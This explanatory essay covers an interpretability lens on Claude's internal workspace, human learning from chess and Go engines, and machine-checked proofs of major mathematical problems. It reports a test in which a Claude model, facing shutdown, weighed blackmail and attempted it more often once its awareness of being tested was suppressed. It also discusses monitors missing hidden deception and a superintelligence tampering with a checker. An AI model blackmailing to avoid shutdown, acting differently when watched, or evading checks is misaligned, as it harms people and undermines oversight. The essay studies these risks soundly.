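The model evidently had information about the language somewhere else, which it used to write Spanish but not to answer questions about Spanish. It also tracked the length of a line of text so that it could break the line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did when the researchers asked how long the line was.

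When researchers suppressed the most active word patterns altogether, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. With these patterns suppressed, it did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps could hold the intermediate results instead.

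These findings help make sense of the strange explanation of 36 + 59. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would calculate them. A model might be able to report those results correctly without having access to how it added 4 and 17, much as people can recall that 6 × 3 is 18 without knowing how they retrieved the answer. The study didn't test this, however. Swapping numbers also worked less reliably than swapping countries, so the model may do some of its arithmetic outside the J-space.

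### How similar is this to human awareness?

The study takes its idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all the other processes can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the study with Anthropic's team while it was in progress, and the team ran some of the experiments to answer their questions.

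They agree that the J-space does much of what a workspace should do. The model can report what is in the J-space and use the same item for many purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. Across a wider range of concepts, though, such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

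The human workspace has a sharp threshold. A word flashed very briefly on a screen either enters awareness or doesn't, and brain activity jumps suddenly when it does. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in the model by giving it a mixture of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". In the early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 40% of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other.

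People can keep only about three or four things in mind at once. About 25 word patterns are typically active in the J-space, but many of them belong to a single idea. After the model read "shark", for instance, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers gave the model a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and just one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether these limits work like the human ones.

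Other differences seem harder to dismiss. The brain keeps a thought going by passing signals round in loops, but a language model has no loops within a forward pass. It can look back at its earlier internal states, which people can't do, but it has to write something down to think for longer than one pass allows. Dehaene and Naccache add that a language model has no body and that a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections, so it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

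None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. *J-Space*, an explanation of the study on the website Hugging Face, concludes that the study doesn't demonstrate subjective experience or its absence. People who want an explanation from a machine can leave the question open. It matters to them that a model, like a person, can report some of its internal states and not others. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that models also make up explanations, as people do. They compare the model's account of how it added numbers with the photograph experiment, although they say that the evidence is still thin.

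### What the lens leaves out

The lens shows things a model doesn't choose to write, so it can help people find out what the model is aiming at. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented emails showing that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of trials, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

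Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. People could not have learned this from the behaviour alone. In most trials it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The lens gives a list of words without showing how the model uses them. If the list includes "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can only guess how they fit together. The word "leverage" might mean that the model is planning blackmail or that it has noticed the opportunity and rejected it. At some points the list makes no sense to anyone. To trace the mechanism, people would also need to know how the concepts got into the workspace, and the researchers haven't worked that out.

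A model could also do something harmful without using the workspace. If training had made a kind of deception as automatic as breaking a line of text, the lens might show no sign of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every dangerous plan.

Another problem with reading a superintelligence's thoughts this way is that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, and nearly all of those tokens come from human writing. Even "prompt injection", an ordinary term for instructions hidden in a text to mislead a model, shows up as two separate words, which people can put together because they already know the term. If a machine had formed a concept that no person had ever needed, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing at all, and people would have to learn the concept before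 they could recognise it.

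## What have chess and Go players learned from machines that beat them?

Machines have been beating the best chess players since Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in 1997, and the best Go players since 2016, so games offer the longest record of what people can learn from superhuman play. In a study published in 2025, four of the world's best chess players practised with ideas found inside a chess program, trying to learn concepts that had no names and that researchers could describe only roughly.

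### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, which pressed on a white stone from the fifth line in from the edge. Players had learned to avoid this because it usually lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and ten years later Hassabis (2026) still calls the move creative in *From games to biology and beyond*.

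AlphaGo combined something like intuition with something like calculation. One of its neural networks learned to predict a strong player's next move, which the Go school Go Magic compares to making educated guesses. The program then searched through possible continuations. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reports that AlphaGo trained on 30 million Go moves and then on millions of games against itself.

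Wired reported in 2016 that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search favoured it over the moves its network had learned to expect from people. Lee's only win, in the fourth game, depended on one of his moves that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely.

### One glance or many moves ahead

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues measured its Elo rating with and without its search in "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017). A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win about ten games for every one they lose.

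| Program | Looks ahead? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo as it beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo as it beat Lee in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing each move in a single forward pass without search, played almost as well as the program that had used search to beat a professional. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the network with search would win about 200,000 games for every one it lost to the network alone, though nobody could play enough games to check.

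Much of the network's quick judgment also came from search. During training, the program looked ahead in each position and adjusted the network towards the moves that came out best. In the same way, a chess master who has practised a pattern for years can recognise immediately what used to take calculation.

A chess network reached a similar standard by learning from another program's calculations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) had the chess program Stockfish evaluate 15 billion moves, which would have taken about 24 years one at a time, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the results. Without searching ahead, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes for all their moves. That is grandmaster level, but people would probably do better against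 it in slower games, where they have more time to calculate.

Researchers have since built other strong chess networks that don't search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe one that recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only move that kept the draw. Fortresses are awkward for programs that rely on search, because looking further ahead never shows that an attack will fail. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a newer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level in a single pass. (The five games it won in that study are weak evidence of this, since its human opponent was rated only a little over 2100.)

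Looking ahead still helps chess programs in unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network that chose moves without looking ahead adapted to some extent when the pieces started on shuffled squares, but played worse than programs that looked ahead.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

A program that searches is easier to learn from because people can read the lines of play it considered. Researchers used such lines to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without seeing any human games. AlphaZero still arrived at many human ideas. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many familiar chess concepts from its internal activity.

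Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They compared the line AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line. In symbols, they found the list of weights *v* that makes

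‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, while *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. Multiplying the activity by the weights gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The first condition keeps the total size of the weights small, which sets most of them to zero and makes the concept simpler. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

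Most of the patterns the researchers found were useless for teaching, because some represented ideas that people already knew and others applied to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

They then tested whether another machine could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that any improvement came from the concept and not just from extra practice. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

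To check for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between strong humans. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. A concept could pass this test because it was rare in human games, even if a grandmaster would have recognised it.

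The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers thank them by name in the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each player first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation and no indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

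| Player (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The published table gives the last player's gain as 6 points, but the scores beside it are about 9 points apart.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black drove it away with a pawn. That pawn move weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a poor trade, and carry on developing. White is better in that line only because the pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost. When the grandmaster saw the line, they called the bishop move clever and explained how the pawn would help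 White's later attack. They had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training, and solved two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before training but got a similar puzzle wrong afterwards, rejecting the right move because Black could keep an extra pawn. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

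The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which the researchers report a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But the results for the separate concepts seem to imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the researchers suggest.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines, or who studied lines chosen at random. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the second set of puzzles might have been easier and that the players might just have learned to look for strange moves. The study is quite convincing evidence that grandmasters could follow some of AlphaZero's plans after seeing them, but weaker evidence that they learned to find such plans themselves.

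### Human Go since 2016

A much larger study looks at how professional Go players changed after AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It uses KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo rated best. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

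The quality of play hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves scored about 0.6 points higher than before, and the gap between them and new moves shrank to about 0.1. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

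To test whether players had simply memorised KataGo's moves, Shin and colleagues looked at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that these had improved too. Players also replied better when an opponent made a move KataGo wouldn't have made. Play improved between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only repeating whole openings from memory. But a professional could learn how KataGo handles a common arrangement of stones in one corner and use that knowledge in thousands of different games. This goes beyond memorising a sequence and is much like the pattern recognition that human expertise normally relies on, but the player doesn't need to know why the pattern works.

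The study covers only the first 60 moves, and professional games often last more than 200. Nuñez (2026), in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, argues that play after move 60 hasn't improved at all. Nuñez, who taught Go, sees no evidence that players understand the programs' moves well enough to keep playing better after the opening. One reader suggested that the programs' ideas might be easiest for people to use in the opening. That seems plausible, because later fights depend more on exact calculation, and people don't learn to calculate faster by studying a faster program's moves.

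How people study probably matters too. A commenter on the writer Henrik Karlsson's website points out that a single recommended move teaches little, because a slight change elsewhere on the board can make a different move best. Seeing the sequences behind the recommendation teaches much more. Nuñez describes students who secretly consulted programs during games and believed they were learning. A move can look obvious once a program has shown it, and students may not discover that they haven't learned it until they play without the program.

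### Learning without keeping up

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that learning from a superhuman mind is different from keeping up with it. He says the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can't understand what the chess engine Stockfish does or why. He offers no evidence for this, and it is too strong as a general claim, because one grandmaster explained AlphaZero's bishop move well after seeing it.

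But his distinction is a good one. Even after training, the four grandmasters missed 27 of 51 puzzles, and the researchers had chosen the ideas in the puzzles because another machine could learn them. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't learn. The machines also improved much faster than the players. DeepMind's Go programs gained more than 1,400 rating points from the version that played Lee to AlphaGo Zero, which came out the following year.

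People may also become less independent as they improve. Professionals now train with KataGo every day and copy its suggestions, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. Griffin complains that players have all begun to think alike. This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' findings, which use data ending in 2021, because players might explore new ideas for a few years and then settle on the same ones. Lee, who retired in 2019, said that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" in a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, as quoted by the user towforce on the chess forum TalkChess.

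People have also learned about the machines' weaknesses. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo. The program lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. He understood this weakness well enough to exploit it, though he was a far weaker player overall and had needed another program to find it.

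### Why games are a favourable case

Chess players always know a program's goal, and they can check an idea by playing it out as often as they like. Doctors can't test a machine's advice this way, because they can't give the same patient two treatments and compare the results. They may also disagree about which result is better, if one treatment offers a longer life and the other a more comfortable one.

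Chess ideas are also unusually easy to teach. A position fits on 64 squares, and a few lines of notation can record a whole plan, so Schut and colleagues could teach new concepts without finding words for them. The rules stay the same while people study, so a grandmaster who spends a month on one of AlphaZero's ideas can still use it afterwards. Mathematics also has fixed rules, but its arguments can be far longer than any line of chess.

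Tournaments ban computer help, so a grandmaster who has learned only a small part of AlphaZero's strategy can use it against a human opponent with the same limits. A company whose competitors let machines make their decisions would have no such protection.

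## Can people rely on machine reasoning that they cannot follow?

Anyone who doubts a chess program's plan can play it out on a board. Readers can also check a mathematical proof one step at a time, but it may be too long for anyone to finish checking. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs on three famous problems. Mathematicians rewrote the first, from May, in a few pages and soon improved on it. The second, from September, came as a long manuscript with a separate version for a computer to check. When the third appeared in November, even the mathematician who released it didn't understand all of it.

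### A proof that people improved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when *n* dots are drawn on a flat sheet. A long row of evenly spaced dots gives about one pair per dot, and a square grid gives about two. Erdős got more pairs from a finer grid. If the dots have whole-number coordinates, each dot near the middle has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the drawing by a factor of √65 makes all those distances one unit. Using larger numbers in place of 65 can give each dot more neighbours, but their number grows very slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For large sets, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* to the power 1.01, or 1.001, or any other fixed power above 1.

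An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. When OpenAI announced the result in May, nine mathematicians had their own, shorter version of the proof ready. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents it, followed by comments from each of them. Erdős's grid comes from the ordinary whole numbers, while the model built grids in many dimensions from richer number systems, called number fields, and then flattened them onto the plane.

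Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why specialists could easily have missed this. The obvious way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of its grid. This gives the same count as Erdős's grid for any field, so there seems to be no reason to try others. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and moved to fields of higher and higher dimension. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the dimension, but the calculations were daunting and such attempts often fail.

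People also improved the proof. Sawin saw that one prime number was enough at a point where the model had used many. In the nine mathematicians' version, the count grows like *n* to a power that exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had raised the power to 1.014 within about a week. This improvement is good evidence of understanding, because people could make it only after learning the idea.

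Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, which helps a lot when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. Sawin told him that another would be to try number fields of increasing dimension while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that a list for the best human work on a closely related problem would be much longer.

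On this measure, a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to explain. A fast machine could try thousands of ideas that fail and then give people only the hints for the one that works. But people still have to be willing to read the proof, even if it is short. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks his colleagues might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the rewritten argument had been a bit longer.

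### A proof that a program can check

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A formal proof leaves much less room for persuasion because its author writes every definition and step in a language such as Lean, and a program can then check that each step follows from the earlier ones. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Mathematicians later adopted it, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to be sure that one of his own proofs was right.

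A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel with AI models, which are statistical and can make mistakes that sound sensible. The kernel applies the same fixed rules literally whether the author is careful or careless, so people don't have to trust the author.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, written in 14,831 lines of Lean. It assumes two earlier published results, which the researchers compared by hand with the original publications. Another team's formal version relies on the same two results but has about 33,000 lines. The mathematicians' written proof takes only a few pages. The length of a formal proof therefore depends a good deal on how someone wrote it, and is a poor measure of how hard the idea is.

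### When the checked proof is a different one

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can break down, and published a long manuscript and a formal version in Lean.

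It would be natural to assume that Lean had checked the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it hadn't, at least not all of it. They begin with a much simpler case. They gave a chatbot a false proof that the expression

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The false proof claims that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is easy to refute, because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the supposed equivalent is −1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct form, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is never negative in that range. Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think that the original argument was right.

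Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written proof in OpenAI's manuscript differs from the formal proof. The first is an estimate that limits how fast the solution of an equation can vary. To control a given number of derivatives (rates of change) of the solution, the manuscript uses that number plus four derivatives of the input, while the formal proof needs that number plus five. This difference may be only bookkeeping. The second concerns pressure, for which the formal proof establishes a different estimate by a different method.

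They accept that the formal proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that anything in the manuscript is wrong. But people who want to know why a flow breaks down will read the manuscript, and Lean has not verified all of its argument, so experts still need to review it in the usual way.

The mismatch arises because an AI system translating a proof revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check whether the code follows the original argument. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof. A language model can similarly get a sum right and then describe a method it didn't use.

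Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, a problem they show is harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop. Like Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments, this claim covers all possible cases. A patient expert can still compare one page of a manuscript with one page of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this and found it very slow.

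### Seventeen million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are up to any point. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the true count always stays close to this estimate. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes. If the hypothesis is true, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

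On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written account of the argument. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began working on it in earnest on 6 October and reached the general version on 16 November.

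Alpöge chose the directions to explore, and Claude developed many of the arguments. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. A mathematician can ordinarily answer questions about a proof that carries his name, but Alpöge had to rely partly on Claude.

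### Four checks

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. They based this confidence on checks they had run, which corresponded to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

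Buzzard's list starts with whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. No program can settle this, so people have to read and understand the statement. It is short, and it was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the code, points out that two files contain everything the proof claims, and the other 175,185 contain only supporting material.

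The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process every file without an error. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical copies of the finished proof.

A proof that compiles may still prove the wrong statement. If a file redefined "prime" to mean "equal to 2" and then proved that every prime is even, the kernel would accept the proof because it follows from the definition. To rule out such tricks, the communities wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

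Finally, the kernel could have a bug. Programmers have written several other checkers in different languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided the standard foundations of mathematics are sound. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. All the checkers accepted it. HeadTopics reports that one took just over three minutes and another about 28.

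The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This leaves out a mistake in the formal statement, which is very unlikely because so many experts have read the statement. The evidence for this proof is much better than for most published proofs, which usually rely on a few referees who may not have checked every line.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a second proof that appeared the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. One expert had been reading it for months before Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems. Experts could read Masullo's proof, but they had better reason to rely on the first one, which they couldn't read.

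However, the checks establish only that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the basic rules of mathematics. They don't show which ideas in the 17 million lines of new number theory matter, or whether those ideas would work on other problems.

### The search for a readable version

Alpöge said in his announcement that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A full-time reader would need about 125 years to read them at a page an hour. Three days later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said he had been joking and apologised for the reactions he had caused. He also acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary.

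Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. ITHome reports that they could remove only about 8%, and that what was left never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds the tools for that argument, including well-established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had much more success. They replaced the definitions with everything they stood for, which produced one long argument without divisions between files and exposed repetitions that the divisions had hidden. Then they simplified the argument and reorganized it under new definitions. Some parts needed an entirely new line of reasoning.

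| Version | Length | State at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Passed several independent checkers |
| Sernau's readable version | About 300,000 lines of Lean | Passed several independent checkers |
| Sernau's compact version | About 76,000 lines of Lean | Passed several independent checkers |
| Michael Rubinstein's account | 265 pages (22 November draft) | Incomplete |
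| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | No full independent review |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | No full independent review |

At a page an hour, reading the longest of the written accounts would take about ten months of full-time work. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that AI did much of the work on the two longest accounts. As with Navier–Stokes, a written account may therefore contain mistakes even if the Lean proof it describes is correct.

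Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has also summarised the argument in 15 steps. An even shorter outline appears in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide. The hard part concerns certain sums over the prime numbers. It shows that there are stretches of the number line, starting as far out as anyone likes, where these sums stay below a ceiling:

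sum up to *x* ≤ *x*^(1/2 + 9*ε*) for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2)

Here *Y* marks the start of the stretch and *ε* can be arbitrarily small. If the sums stay below this ceiling, the zeta function has no zeros to the right of Riemann's line and, by symmetry, none to the left.

A mathematician could follow this outline in a few minutes and still have no idea why the ceiling holds. Nearly all the difficulty is in that step, which combines techniques from several fields that few people have mastered together. The plan that makes sense only to someone who knows chemistry, contract law and advertising is similar, but mathematicians have good reason to believe they can work through this step together.

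### Knowing that, without knowing why

The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested ordering machine-assisted results by how well people have digested them. Torres reports how Tao applied this to three claims announced on 20 November. A proof that fluid flows can break down under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was already readable. A new Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which claimed a stronger result than OpenAI's, was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

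The least digested proof in Tao's order had the most thorough machine checks, so the order doesn't track reliability. It matters to people who want to use the proof's ideas, but people who need only the conclusion can use it immediately. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if", and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to rely on them.

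But mathematicians wanted more from the problem than its answer, which nearly all of them already expected. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said people valued such problems partly because a solution would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Thomas Bloom applied a similar test to the unit-distance result and concluded that it partly passed. The result showed that number theory is more relevant to geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

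An early attempt to build on the Riemann proof shows how far people can get before they fully understand it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider class of functions. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiled and relied on three extra assumptions. Someone still had to establish that these matched the published theorems they were meant to represent because, as with the original proof, the machine could check nearly everything except whether the formal statements meant what people thought.

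### Why checking can be easier

Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find a proof that one checker accepted in three minutes. Small problems can also take much longer to solve than to check. A person looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 1,022,117 could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would reach the answer at the 169th prime, 1,009. Checking that 1,009 × 1,013 is correct takes only one multiplication.

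In both cases the solver has to search through possibilities that mostly fail, while the checker looks only at the one that worked. Most computer scientists believe that for many kinds of problem, finding a solution must take far longer than checking it. Nobody has proved this, and the question, known as P versus NP, is another Millennium Prize Problem.

Some claims are much harder to check. In the earlier problem of choosing the best combination from 100 possible projects, people can quickly work out the value of any combination a machine proposes. But the proposal alone doesn't prove that no other combination is better, and there are too many others to compare one by one. A written proof might exist but be far too long to check, even for a computer.

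In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes test claims much better by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with enormous computing power tries to convince a checker with very little that a claim is true. The checker chooses its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare answers that hide that the claim is false.

### Testing a stronger mind with a coin

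Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a simple example in their paper "Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity". It involves two networks, each with six dots and six lines. Network A is a ring of six dots, and Network B is two separate triangles. A prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that moving or renumbering the dots could never turn one into the other. Anyone can see this with six dots, but the example assumes that the checker can't, as would be the case with many networks of several thousand dots.

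The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose a network. Say it lands on tails, which means network B. She renumbers the dots at random and sends the prover only a list of the lines:

1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2

The prover has to identify the network. It finds no path from dot 1 to dot 2, so the network must be in two pieces, and it answers B. The checker compares this answer with her coin toss, then repeats the test with a new toss.

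If the networks are different, a strong enough prover is right every time. If they are the same network drawn in two ways, the renumbered list could equally well have come from either drawing. It then contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. It has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of passing twenty.

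The checker needs only a coin and a way of shuffling numbers. By the end she can be almost certain that the networks are different, but she hasn't learned how they differ. If the prover could see the coin flips, it could pass every round with a false claim. A superintelligence might find it easier to break into the checker's computer and see the coin flips than to answer honestly.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that conversations of this general kind can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an unreasonable amount of time. One example is the claim that no combination of 100 projects is better than a given one. Another is the claim that White can force a win from a certain position in a chess-like game on a very large board, as long as the rules limit the number of moves. The checker could check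 this claim without following White's strategy.

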